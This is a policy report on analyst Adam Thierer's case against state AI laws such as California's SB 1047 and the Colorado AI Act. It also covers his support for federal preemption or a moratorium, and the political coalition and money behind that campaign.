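# Adam Thierer's Opposition to State AI Laws and Support for Federal Preemption

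## What does Adam Thierer believe about regulating technology, and who shares his view?

Adam Thierer is an American policy analyst who has written about digital technology and the law since 1991. He works at the R Street Institute, a centre-right think tank in Washington, D.C., and argues that artificial intelligence should not face fifty sets of state rules. He thinks Congress should override many of the AI laws states have passed, and that older laws, such as those on fraud or discrimination, should deal with most of the harm AI does.

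States have passed most AI laws so far. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) counted more than 100 state AI laws in 2024 and none from Congress. Both write for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and wants limits on state regulation. They acknowledge that many of those laws address only harmful uses of AI within one state. Critics call the result a patchwork, meaning that a company operating nationwide must obey many different state laws at once.

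### Thierer's career and his principle

Thierer came to AI after three decades at free-market organisations. According to the R Street Institute's staff page, *Adam Thierer*, he worked for the Adam Smith Institute, the Heritage Foundation and the Cato Institute, and later ran the Progress and Freedom Foundation. Digital media and communications companies partly funded that foundation, which closed in 2010. He then spent 12 years at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, before joining R Street in 2022. In a 2023 post on Technology Liberation Front, a blog hostile to internet regulation, he listed 21 reports, essays and drafts on AI that he had written, some with co-authors, between May 2022 and March 2023. He wrote the post after the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published an open letter calling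 for a six-month pause in AI development. Thierer considered the mood around the letter the fastest-growing "technopanic" of his career.

Thierer's principle, permissionless innovation, predates the debate over state AI laws. In *Permissionless Innovation*, a revised edition of a 2014 book, Thierer (2016) asks whether inventors must get officials' approval before they develop and release something new. His principle holds that new technologies should be allowed by default and restricted only once someone has shown harm. Under the opposite, the precautionary principle, governments may restrict a technology until its makers show that it is safe enough.

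Thierer's main argument against precaution is that the harm it does is hard to see, because nobody misses a service that was never built. He also borrows the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's point that people learn what is safe largely by trying things and sometimes failing, so a rule that demands proof of safety first keeps them from gathering the evidence. Existing dangers then persist because nobody tested the thing that might have reduced them.

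Thierer does allow exceptions. He accepts government restrictions on uranium and bazookas, and he writes that precaution makes sense where the harm is highly probable, physical, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. Even then, he wants a formal cost-benefit analysis. A distant or improbable disaster doesn't meet these conditions, however large it would be, and many of the dangers that worry AI safety researchers are distant or improbable. Ordinary unfairness doesn't meet them either, because it is not catastrophic.

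Software that ranks job applicants illustrates the difference. A precautionary, or ex ante, law would impose duties before any harm occurs. The developer might have to test whether the tool scores women or black applicants lower, keep records of the tests and pay an outside auditor. California's AB 1018, a 2025 bill that Perault and Ramaswamy criticise, would have required similar evaluations and audits, and the Colorado AI Act, which Thierer opposes, also puts duties on developers in advance. Under Thierer's approach, the developer can sell the tool without first meeting such duties. If it turns out to discriminate, rejected applicants or a government agency can sue under civil rights law, which applies whether a manager or a program made the choice. This is an ex post rule, which penalises or compensates harm afterwards. Thierer and two co-authors argue in an essay, which he quotes on Technology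 Liberation Front, that civil rights, consumer protection and product recall laws already govern algorithms, and that lawmakers can add new tools as actual problems arise.

Ex post regulation avoids a good deal of paperwork for harmless tools, but it depends on someone noticing the harm. A rejected applicant seldom sees the ranking, let alone how the software scored everyone else, and the records required by an ex ante law are often needed as evidence in a later lawsuit.

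Thierer has conceded that both principles are looser than their names suggest. In the Technology Liberation Front post *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), he wrote that the precautionary principle comes in many versions and that neither side has an agreed definition of technological harm. The lack of a definition is the more damaging admission, because a rule of "allowed until harmful" settles very little until people agree on what counts as harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, takes a middle position. Its chapter *The PP and innovation* records the criticism that precaution can paralyse decisions, then gives examples of how governments may partly reconcile precaution with innovation.

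### The internet "born free"

Thierer's confidence in his default comes largely from the history of the US ban on commercial use of the internet, which lasted until the early 1990s. He quotes a 1982 handbook from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that warned students it was illegal to send email for profit over ARPAnet, the internet's forerunner. In *Permissionless Innovation*, he argues that the ban seemed harmless at the time because nobody could imagine what it was preventing.

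Policy changed when the Clinton administration opened the internet to business. In the Telecommunications Act of 1996, Congress chose not to regulate the internet like broadcasting or telephony, and Section 230 of the act shielded online services from liability for what their users post. In a 1997 framework, the White House declared that "the private sector should lead", and in 1998 the Internet Tax Freedom Act blocked discriminatory taxes on the internet at every level of government.

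In *White House Overreach on AI*, his March 2024 testimony to a House subcommittee, Thierer (2024) summed up the period by saying that the country had let digital technologies be "born free". He credited that choice with American dominance. By a commercial website's ranking of market value, 18 of the 25 largest digital companies are American. The ranking shows that American companies lead, but not that light regulation caused their lead, and critics dispute whether AI resembles the early internet.

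He drew lessons for AI from the same history. He noted that America never created a Federal Computer Commission and relied instead on agencies that long predated computers, so he argued that Congress should review those agencies' powers before it creates anything new. He also said lawmakers should judge what AI systems do, not how developers build them, and should preempt state and local laws that form a confusing patchwork. Preemption has a precedent in the 1990s settlement, which bound the states as well. Section 230 displaces inconsistent state law, and the Internet Tax Freedom Act began as a three-year moratorium on state taxation of internet access that Congress later made permanent. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The unfinished state AI regulation debate* cites the tax moratorium as a precedent for AI.

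### How federal law can displace state law

Federal preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which ranks valid federal law above state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by passing a statute that bars states from regulating a subject. Courts can also find preemption where a state law conflicts with a federal one. Congress must have the constitutional power to legislate, and for AI the obvious source is its power over interstate commerce. Congress can bar state rules without writing any of its own, as a moratorium does.

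A second doctrine, the dormant Commerce Clause, limits state laws even where Congress has not acted. Courts read Congress's power over interstate commerce as an implied limit on the states, so a judge may strike down a state law that burdens such commerce. Perault and Ramaswamy explain that a state may not discriminate against outside businesses to favour its own, which few AI bills do. It also may not impose burdens on interstate commerce that are "clearly excessive" relative to the local benefits, a test known as Pike balancing, after a 1970 case. Some courts also forbid states to regulate conduct wholly outside their borders, though some commentators think this is now only one factor in the balancing.

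In the leading recent case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs. Pork producers elsewhere had objected that the ban reached their farms. Producers could convert all their operations, keep a separate supply for California or stop selling there, and the cost of complying did not by itself make the burden excessive. Four dissenting justices would have struck the law down, citing, among other things, a 9.2 per cent price increase. Pike balancing survives because six of the nine justices wanted to keep it.

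Perault and Ramaswamy argue that AI developers don't have the choices that pork producers had in *Ross*. They say a firm that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot keep it out of New York, and a startup cannot build a version for each state. This is an investor's legal brief, and it is more persuasive for firms that release their models openly than for a large company that sells access through customer accounts and knows where its customers are. After *Ross*, a challenge based only on compliance costs would probably fail, which helps explain why Thierer and his allies focus on Congress.

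### The coalition and its money

*Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a letter to Congress dated 28 January, is the best record of who acts together. It comes from Americans for Prosperity, the main advocacy group of the political network that the industrialists Charles and David Koch built. Forty-three people signed it, including Thierer for R Street. They ask for federal law to preempt "certain" AI-specific state laws for a limited period while Congress works out a national framework. Existing laws would continue to apply. The signers argue that a patchwork of state laws raises costs that consumers end up paying and hurts startups more than large firms, but they don't estimate those costs. They also don't name any state law, say how long preemption should last or describe what the framework should contain, which makes it easier to get many people to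 sign.

The think tanks on the list include the Competitive Enterprise Institute and the Abundance Institute, whose head of AI policy, Neil Chilson, often writes with Thierer. Eleven state-level free-market groups also signed, such as the Goldwater Institute in Arizona and the Mackinac Center in Michigan. Other signatories are trade associations whose members would bear the compliance costs: NetChoice, the Consumer Technology Association and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. Fewer than 43 of the signatories are independent of one another, since Concerned Veterans for America and the LIBRE Initiative belong to the same Koch network as the organiser.

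Cato, a16z and the technology-policy think tank TechFreedom did not sign, but that is weak evidence that they disagree. Cato and a16z both appear, with Google and Meta, on the Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations*, which the committee apparently compiled for the 2025 moratorium proposal.

One signatory, Build American AI, connects the letter to much larger sums of money. According to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025), it is an offshoot of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may raise and spend unlimited money for or against candidates). Build American AI is a nonprofit and need not name its donors. Leading the Future wants one national AI framework that overrides state laws.

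The network's fundraising total depends on which groups are counted. NOTUS (2026) reported that the network claimed to have raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, including money for affiliated committees and nonprofits, while the super PAC's federal filing showed $50.3 million. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of the writer Molly White's tracker, puts the super PAC's receipts for the 2026 election cycle at $75.1 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a16z, gave $50 million of that, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave $25 million. Stan (2026) reported in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that Brockman described the gift as personal and told staff in June 2026 that he had no plans to give more. By then, OpenAI had declared that no outside political group speaks for it.

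Other AI money supports stronger safeguards through a rival network, Public First. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million, and that Anthropic has given millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not be spent on elections. The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act on AI safety who ran for Congress in 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost the primary to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety.

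### Principle and interest

In the 2016 book, Thierer denied that his principle was about "protecting corporate profits", and his conduct since then fits the denial. When press reports in June 2026 described a White House plan to give technology firms some preemption if they backed a set of online safety bills, he and his colleague Josh Withrow urged the companies to refuse. In the R Street Institute's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills* (2026), they objected that the bills would restrict speech and force age checks on users, and predicted "Swiss cheese" preemption that left existing state rules in place. The R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026) records that he and Chilson criticised the government's intervention against Anthropic the same month, although they reject the company's regulatory strategy.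 He opposes federal restrictions as readily as state ones. In September, in *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), he attacked a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligence.

Grantable's *R Street Institute*, a compilation of tax filings, shows $28.3 million in grants to Thierer's employer, R Street, between 2018 and 2025, the largest from the Hewlett Foundation ($7.1 million) and the Knight Foundation ($2.1 million). Such filings cover foundation grants and would miss direct gifts from companies. Mercatus, his previous employer, has received millions from the Charles G. Koch Charitable Foundation, according to DeSmog's *The Koch Network Is Pushing Trump to Accelerate AI, Documents Show* (2025). None of this suggests that money formed his opinions, which were in print years before a16z's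 founders or Brockman financed a campaign for preemption. Money probably has more effect on which arguments reach Congress with an organised campaign behind them.

The allies agree much less about what should replace state rules. Thierer wants Congress to pass separate bills on matters such as privacy and driverless cars, an approach the Competitive Enterprise Institute prefers to a comprehensive federal law. Writing for a16z, Perault and Ramaswamy propose that Congress govern the national market for AI models while states police harmful uses within their borders. They see no constitutional problem with a New York bill on chatbots that pose as licensed professionals. Thierer is more wary of such laws. In the R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026), he says a costly patchwork is growing in areas such as chatbots, deepfakes and algorithmic pricing. In Cato's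 *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) hopes for a light federal law that addresses "core concerns".

The companies and their political committees are even more flexible. OpenAI has requested mandatory federal rules and asked California to strengthen a state law it once opposed, according to *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026). An article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office reports that Leading the Future supported the final RAISE Act after New York's governor secured weaker reporting duties and penalties. In the same article, Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First, accepts that preemption would be natural if Washington adopted comprehensive rules. For these groups, the dispute is largely about what states would get in return for accepting preemption.

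### The division on the right

Many conservatives reject federal preemption on any terms offered so far. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas tried to save a moratorium on state AI laws by agreeing with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee to shorten it to five years and exempt state rules on children's online safety and copyright. Blackburn then withdrew her support, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which favours preemption, reports that Republican opponents objected on states' rights grounds and thought the measure did too little for child safety and data privacy. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group focused on marriage and children, also defends the states' power to regulate AI.

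Republican states have used that power. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas signed a broad AI law in June 2025. In Utah, legislators took up HB 286, a transparency bill, with help from the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group. The group's policy director told the Washington Examiner that 91 per cent of both Republicans and Democrats supported the bill, though this figure comes from one of its backers. The Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy* also reports conservative suspicion of the left-wing foundations that fund such groups.

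Supporters of preemption answer with an argument about self-government. The signatories of the January letter argue that if a few large states set the rules for products sold everywhere, people in other states live under laws made by legislators they cannot vote out. This argument is difficult for conservatives in Texas or Tennessee because preemption would remove their own state's laws along with California's.

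In his 2024 testimony, Thierer approvingly quoted a letter in which twenty state attorneys general, led by Utah's, opposed any federal effort to "centralize governmental control" over AI through President Biden's executive order. One page later, he asked Congress to preempt state AI laws. Someone who objects to any government restricting technology in advance can consistently hold both positions, but they are harder to reconcile for a Republican who objects to central power itself.

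## Why did he oppose California's SB 1047 and the Colorado AI Act?

Thierer opposed both laws mainly because they put duties on companies before anyone had shown harm. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, concerned disasters that a few very expensive models might cause. Colorado's SB 24-205 concerned ordinary decisions about jobs, loans and housing. The governor signed it in May 2024, but the state replaced it two years later, before it took effect.

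### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 with the backing of three advocacy groups, including the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to frontier models, the most capable of their time. It covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered a model made by further training an existing frontier model, if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would have risen only with inflation.

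SB 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It also meant harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same act by a person would be a serious crime. The definition included other harms of similar gravity but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

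Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol that included tests for critical harm. The developer would have published a redacted copy of the protocol. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and the developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney general. The shutdown duty would have covered only copies under the developer's control, not copies of an openly released model running on other people's machines.

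The attorney general could sue over any violation, but the largest fines applied only if the violation caused actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Those fines could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. If the compute cost $100 million, a first fine could have been up to $10 million.

### Thierer's objections and the supporters' reply

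Thierer set out his case against SB 1047 in a post for R Street on 30 September 2024, the day after the bill was vetoed. He wrote that it rested on "hypothetical harms", which was literally true, since no AI model had caused mass casualties. But his principle makes an exception for catastrophes that are likely and near, so the disagreement is about whether the bill's critical harms were likely or near.

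Anthropic, which SB 1047 would have regulated, saw potential for serious misuse in as little as one to three years and doubted that Congress or the market would deal with it adequately, as Kohler (2024) reports in *All Eyes on Sacramento* for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank on international affairs. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, made Thierer's point more sharply, calling the science of AI safety underdeveloped. If nobody can reliably test whether a model would help build a weapon, requiring developers to test for it may create paperwork and do little for safety.

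Supporters replied that the bill required only reasonable care, the usual standard in negligence cases, and that nobody would have to prove a model safe. The blogger thezvi stressed this in *Guide to SB 1047* and noted that the bill's main duties did not apply below $100 million in compute. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio called the bill a "bare minimum" because it let companies design their own tests.

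Thierer also called the threshold arbitrary. Any single number would be arbitrary, and computing operations measure danger only indirectly. But California's legislators adapted the number from President Biden's executive order on AI, and the cost condition kept small companies outside the bill's scope. Thierer's complaint about a new "general-purpose regulatory bureaucracy" applies better to an earlier draft of the bill. Kohler explains that amendments replaced a planned regulatory division with a nine-member board and left enforcement to the attorney general.

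Thierer was right that SB 1047 reached beyond California. The text did not require a developer to be in California or do business there, and he feared a "compliance nightmare" if other states did the same. Wiener replied that he would welcome a strong federal law that preempted his bill, but he was unwilling to wait for one. After the veto, he complained that companies building extremely powerful technology faced no binding restrictions while Congress remained paralysed (Michigan Public, 2024).

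Thierer objected to SB 1047 mainly because it broke what he considers the most important rule of technology policy, which is that lawmakers should regulate what a system does in the world rather than how capable it is. Under that rule, aviation regulators would deal with AI in aircraft, drug regulators with AI in medicine and road safety regulators with AI in cars, and anyone injured by a product could sue. This works well enough when a known company sells a known product.

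The bill's supporters had a different case in mind. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author backed the bill, al-Qaeda adapts an openly released Meta model for terrorism. A rule about uses would apply only to al-Qaeda, which would ignore it, and not to Meta, which a state can regulate. A lawsuit after an attack would come too late for the victims, and the damages might exceed what the developer could pay. Thierer's post does not discuss such a case. He also omits that the bill's largest fines depended on harm or an imminent threat, so its penalties, though not its duties, were fairly close to the rule he favored.

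### Newsom's veto

Thierer presented the veto as a victory for his view, which Newsom (2024) partly shared. The governor objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model and ignored whether anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. He wanted policy to be based on evidence and worried about holding back a technology in which California leads. By his count, the state has 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

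Thierer quotes only part of Newsom's reasoning. He writes that Newsom rejected the bill because of "the potential expense of curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". Those words come from the end of a sentence that begins by warning that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so. Newsom was faulting the bill for covering too little as well as for burdening innovation. Thierer also writes that Newsom insisted AI policy must be "led by experts", but Newsom used the phrase to describe work already under way, including risk analyses he had ordered.

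Newsom disagreed with Thierer about precaution and the role of the states, in two passages that Thierer does not mention. He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and called for "proactive guardrails". He also rejected the idea that California has no part in regulating national security risks, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

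The bill's supporters doubted that Newsom meant what he wrote about smaller models. Astral Codex Ten points out that opponents had demanded guarantees that the bill would spare small developers and supporters had gladly given them, so almost nobody was asking for stricter rules on small models. If Newsom's stated reasons were not his real ones, the veto is weak evidence for any theory of regulation, including Thierer's.

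### The frontier laws that followed

Thierer hoped that other states would not copy SB 1047 and expected the federal government to lead on frontier models. Instead, California enacted a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025. New York followed with the RAISE Act, and Illinois legislators passed a similar bill, SB 315, in 2026.

SB 53 relies on disclosure. According to a California Assembly analysis, large developers must publish a transparency report for each model they release and a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers must explain whether and how they manage these risks, but the law does not set a standard for them to meet. Assembly analysts also noted that an earlier version of the bill lacked SB 1047's requirement that developers keep the ability to shut a model down.

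The three measures differ mostly in detail. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, published while the Illinois bill awaited the governor's signature, compares them. All three use the threshold of 10^26 operations. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. California caps fines at $1 million per violation, but the other two allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. The Illinois bill also brings back SB 1047's outside audits.

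Thierer still objects to these laws, but his argument has changed. In early 2026, he and Logan Kolas of the American Consumer Institute, a free-market group, wrote in R Street's *AI Policy Contagion* that catastrophic risks are best left to federal officials, who have better information and the security clearances to weigh the trade-offs. OpenAI had made a similar argument about SB 1047. If officials need secret information to judge a danger, it is harder to dismiss the danger as hypothetical, and the dispute becomes which government should act. Thierer has a reasonable case for the federal government, since a biological weapon is no more dangerous to California than to Nevada, but that doesn't settle what states should do until Congress passes a law.

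### What the Colorado AI Act required

Newsom said SB 1047 failed to consider whether AI was involved in important decisions. Most of Colorado's law applied only where AI influenced such decisions, but Thierer opposed it too.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) mainly covered "high-risk" systems, those that made a "consequential decision" or were a substantial factor in one. Such decisions affect whether, or on what terms, a person gets education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. An AI output was a substantial factor if it helped with the decision and could change the result. Software that ranks job applicants would count even if a manager made the final choice.

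The companies that built these systems (developers) and those that used them (deployers) had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination. The act defined this as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic. Rice, Lamont and Francis (2024) conclude in *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, that the act imposed a duty of care, not a ban. A company whose tool discriminated would probably not be liable if it had taken reasonable care, and courts would presume that it had if it met the act's other requirements.

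Most of those requirements fell on deployers. They had to have a risk management programme and complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial change to the system. The assessment covered the system's purpose, data, performance and any foreseeable risk of discrimination. Deployers also had to tell people in advance that AI would influence a decision. Anyone the decision went against could learn the main reasons, correct wrong data and appeal, to a human reviewer where feasible. Developers had to supply the documentation that deployers needed. Any company that offered an AI system meant to interact with consumers, whether or not it was high-risk, had to tell them it was AI unless that was obvious.

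Only the attorney general could enforce the act, so a rejected applicant could not sue under it. A company that discovered and fixed its own violation had a defence if it also followed a recognised framework for managing AI risks.

### Thierer's objections and Polis's signing statement

Thierer responded to the Colorado AI Act within weeks in R Street's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates*. He argued that existing discrimination laws should come first and that the act would start a "bureaucratic fishing expedition". He also expected other states to copy it, adding to the patchwork of state AI laws.

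His warning about small companies is only partly accurate. He thought mandatory impact assessments would burden small AI providers and open-source developers most, but the Colorado act assigned those assessments to deployers. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt if they did not train the system on their own data and met a few other conditions. His concern about small developers was better founded, because they had no such exemption and would have had to document their systems for customers.

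The bill's main sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, told colleagues that it had started out much broader and that its core was discrimination in high-risk uses. The attorney general's office worried that it had too few guardrails, according to TSS Colorado's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Manny for Colorado's *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law*, a press release on the website of House sponsor Manny Rutinel, quotes a supporter who welcomed the bill for giving workers and consumers basic information about decisions that companies otherwise make out of sight.

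Thierer's strongest support came from Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat and former internet entrepreneur, who signed the bill "with reservations". Polis warned of a "complex compliance regime" and feared for an industry important to the state. Thierer remarked that the signing statement read more like a veto notice. He treated Polis more fairly than he would treat Newsom four months later, since he quoted the sentence in which Polis said the bill's guardrails, limitations and long timeline were adequate for him to sign it. Both men also favored preemption by Congress. The Reason Foundation's *Governor Polis signed Colorado’s restrictive AI law but supports a federal moratorium* quotes Polis as writing that the federal government was better placed to protect consumers and should "limit and preempt varied compliance burdens". If it did not, he wanted Colorado to amend the act.

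### Results and intent

One of Polis's complaints is hard to reconcile with Thierer's own rule for AI policy. Polis wrote that discrimination laws generally prohibit intentional conduct, whereas this one departed from the practice by "regulating the results of AI system use, regardless of intent" (the Kiowa County Press' *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations* prints the passage in full). Thierer called this "an astute observation", and then argued that AI policy should focus on actual outputs and outcomes. But a law that applies because of whom the software turned down, regardless of what its maker intended, regulates outcomes directly.

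Intent is also a poor test of whether software discriminates. A ranking tool might mark down applicants with employment gaps, including many mothers, even though nobody who built or bought it wanted that. Lawyers use the term disparate impact when a neutral practice burdens one group more than others. Rice and colleagues note that federal regulators, data scientists and civil rights advocates argued that rules on AI discrimination must cover disparate impact.

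Polis's claim that the act was a departure is doubtful. Federal employment law has recognised disparate impact since a 1971 Supreme Court decision, so the civil rights laws Thierer relies on already cover some unintended results. Colorado's definition covered only "unlawful" impact, and Rice and colleagues suggest that the sponsor may have meant to clarify existing law without expanding it.

Thierer's best answer would be that the law should apply once harm is proven, rather than require paperwork in advance. He could accept that a biased result is unlawful whatever anyone intended, and still object to assessments and risk programmes for tools that have harmed nobody. His article is consistent with this, since he wanted officials to find and address "direct examples" of real-world discrimination. The position is coherent, but he would have to give up Polis's point about intent. He would also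 need to explain how rejected applicants could get the evidence to prove their case, which Colorado's notices and statements of reasons would have helped them do.

Other states have tried both approaches. Texas requires intent as well as an adverse outcome, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's advisory *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026). Connecticut's 2026 law stops employers from using the software as a defence against a discrimination claim. It also lets courts count voluntary bias testing in a company's favour, which gives companies a reason to test.

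### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado's legislators could not agree on amendments in 2025, so in a special session that August they postponed the act from February to June 2026. Polis then convened a working group of companies, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts to negotiate a new version. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the act in federal court on constitutional grounds, and the Justice Department joined the case in April 2026. Enforcement stopped during the case only because a replacement seemed likely. The court did not decide whether the act was constitutional.

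The replacement, SB 26-189, passed in May 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the duty of care, the risk management programmes and the impact assessments, and applies Colorado's existing discrimination law to automated decisions. Companies must still notify people before using such technology for an important decision. After an adverse outcome, people can request their data, correct it and ask for human review. The attorney general remains the only enforcer, and Arnold & Porter puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. Apart from its notices, the new law is close to what Thierer's rule supports, although it covers a wider range of software than the old one.

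In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, claimed in a proposed policy statement that even the new version "poses many of the same concerns" and that federal law may preempt it. The agency argues that fear of liability will push developers to alter their models' outputs, and that these changes could themselves violate the federal ban on deception.

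State Attorneys General (2026) urged the commission not to adopt the statement, arguing that it wrongly assumes AI outputs are neutral and reliable to begin with and misunderstands how state and federal consumer protection laws work together. Thierer's ally NetChoice, a trade association that signed the January letter to Congress with him, argued in its *Comments for the Record on the Federal Trade Commission Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) that non-binding guidance cannot replace preemption by statute. Thierer and Kolas had already written that the administration could not solve the problem alone.

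### The "AI Terrible Ten"

Thierer and Kolas's article accompanied a longer report, the American Consumer Institute's *The AI Terrible Ten*, which ranks the worst state measure from each of ten categories. Colorado's original act comes first, as the worst of the "AI fairness" laws. Thierer and Kolas write that it tops the list because similar bills keep spreading, including in conservative states. New York's RAISE Act is seventh, as the worst law on frontier models. Six of the ten measures had become law, while the other four, including a Hawaii safety bill and a New York tax on automation, had not. The list also includes measures from Republican-led Florida and Arkansas. The ranking reflects the judgment of people who oppose such laws in principle, not a measurement of harm or cost.

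The report favors the approach taken by Montana and Utah. Montana passed a "right to compute" law that requires restrictions on AI and computing to be "narrowly tailored" to a "compelling government interest". Courts use similar language when they review limits on fundamental rights, so the law puts a heavy burden on the state. Montana could still regulate AI, and it could plausibly argue that preventing discrimination in hiring is a compelling interest. If it passed a law like Colorado's, the main question in a legal dispute would probably be whether impact assessments were a narrow enough way to prevent that discrimination.

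Utah takes a more experimental approach, with a "learning laboratory" in which officials and companies study how existing rules affect new AI products before legislators write more. In 2025 Utah also narrowed its disclosure requirements for AI and added legal protection for companies that follow recognised compliance frameworks. Thierer and Kolas recommend both states' ideas to other legislatures, but neither would end the patchwork of state laws. Each applies only in states that adopt it, so a Montana company that screens job applicants in Denver will still have to follow Colorado's rules.

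## What did he ask Congress to do, and what has happened?

In 2024 Thierer asked Congress for a temporary pause on new AI rules, and in September 2025 he outlined a narrower plan to preempt particular kinds of state law. By early December 2026 Congress had enacted neither. The pause came closer; the House passed a version of it in May 2025, but the Senate removed it.

### The learning period moratorium

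Thierer calls the pause a learning period moratorium, meaning a fixed period in which governments may not add AI-specific rules while the technology develops. Tech Policy Press credits him with first suggesting the idea. He published an article on it on 29 May 2024, the month Colorado passed its AI act. The following week, he attached the article to his testimony, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance* (2024).

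Thierer's moratorium would have bound the federal government as well as the states. It would have blocked new general-purpose AI regulators, licensing schemes, and open-ended liability for algorithms, and it would have preempted state and local rules that interfered with a national market. Existing laws would still have applied. The moratorium would have given small companies and open-source developers time to grow, and policymakers time to find out which problems needed new rules. He also wanted exceptions for fields that states traditionally govern, such as education, insurance, and law enforcement, though he admitted that preemption would be hard to design because AI affects almost every field.

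Thierer did not say how long the pause should last, and his plan for learning during it was limited. Federal agencies would review how their existing rules applied to AI, whether those rules were too burdensome, and how AI could improve government services. He proposed no system for tracking harms during the pause, although legislators would need that information when it ended.

Thierer took two federal laws as models, the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 and the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004. The space act kept federal regulators from burdening the new business of flying people into space. Neither law is a close match for AI, since the tax act did not concern safety and the space act restrained federal regulators rather than states. Congress made the three-year tax moratorium permanent in 2016, and the spaceflight law does not expire until 2028, so critics could reasonably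 expect a pause on AI rules to outlast its original term too.

He preferred a moratorium because he thought gentler measures had failed. For example, the Telecommunications Act of 1996 required the Federal Communications Commission to refrain from regulating in certain cases, but he complains that the agency mostly ignored the requirement.

By April 2025 he was treating the moratorium as a second choice. He told a House working group in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025) that Congress would ideally start by preempting state barriers comprehensively. But he doubted that members could agree on the scope of preemption or on a federal framework, and a moratorium would let them act without settling either. He wanted the moratorium to at least stop states from regulating the power or capabilities of frontier models, and he asked Congress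 to consider covering laws like Colorado's too.

### The ten-year moratorium in the House bill

The House passed its version of the moratorium on 22 May 2025 as part of H.R. 1, the budget bill that Republicans called the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The Consumer Choice Center's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules*, an article in favour of the measure, reprints the text.

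Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, and Thierer wrote a guide to the measure, *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025). They explain that the measure defined an automated decision system as any process derived from AI, statistical modelling or data analytics that issued a score, classification or recommendation and materially influenced a human decision. That would include software that ranks job applicants, and probably an ordinary credit score.

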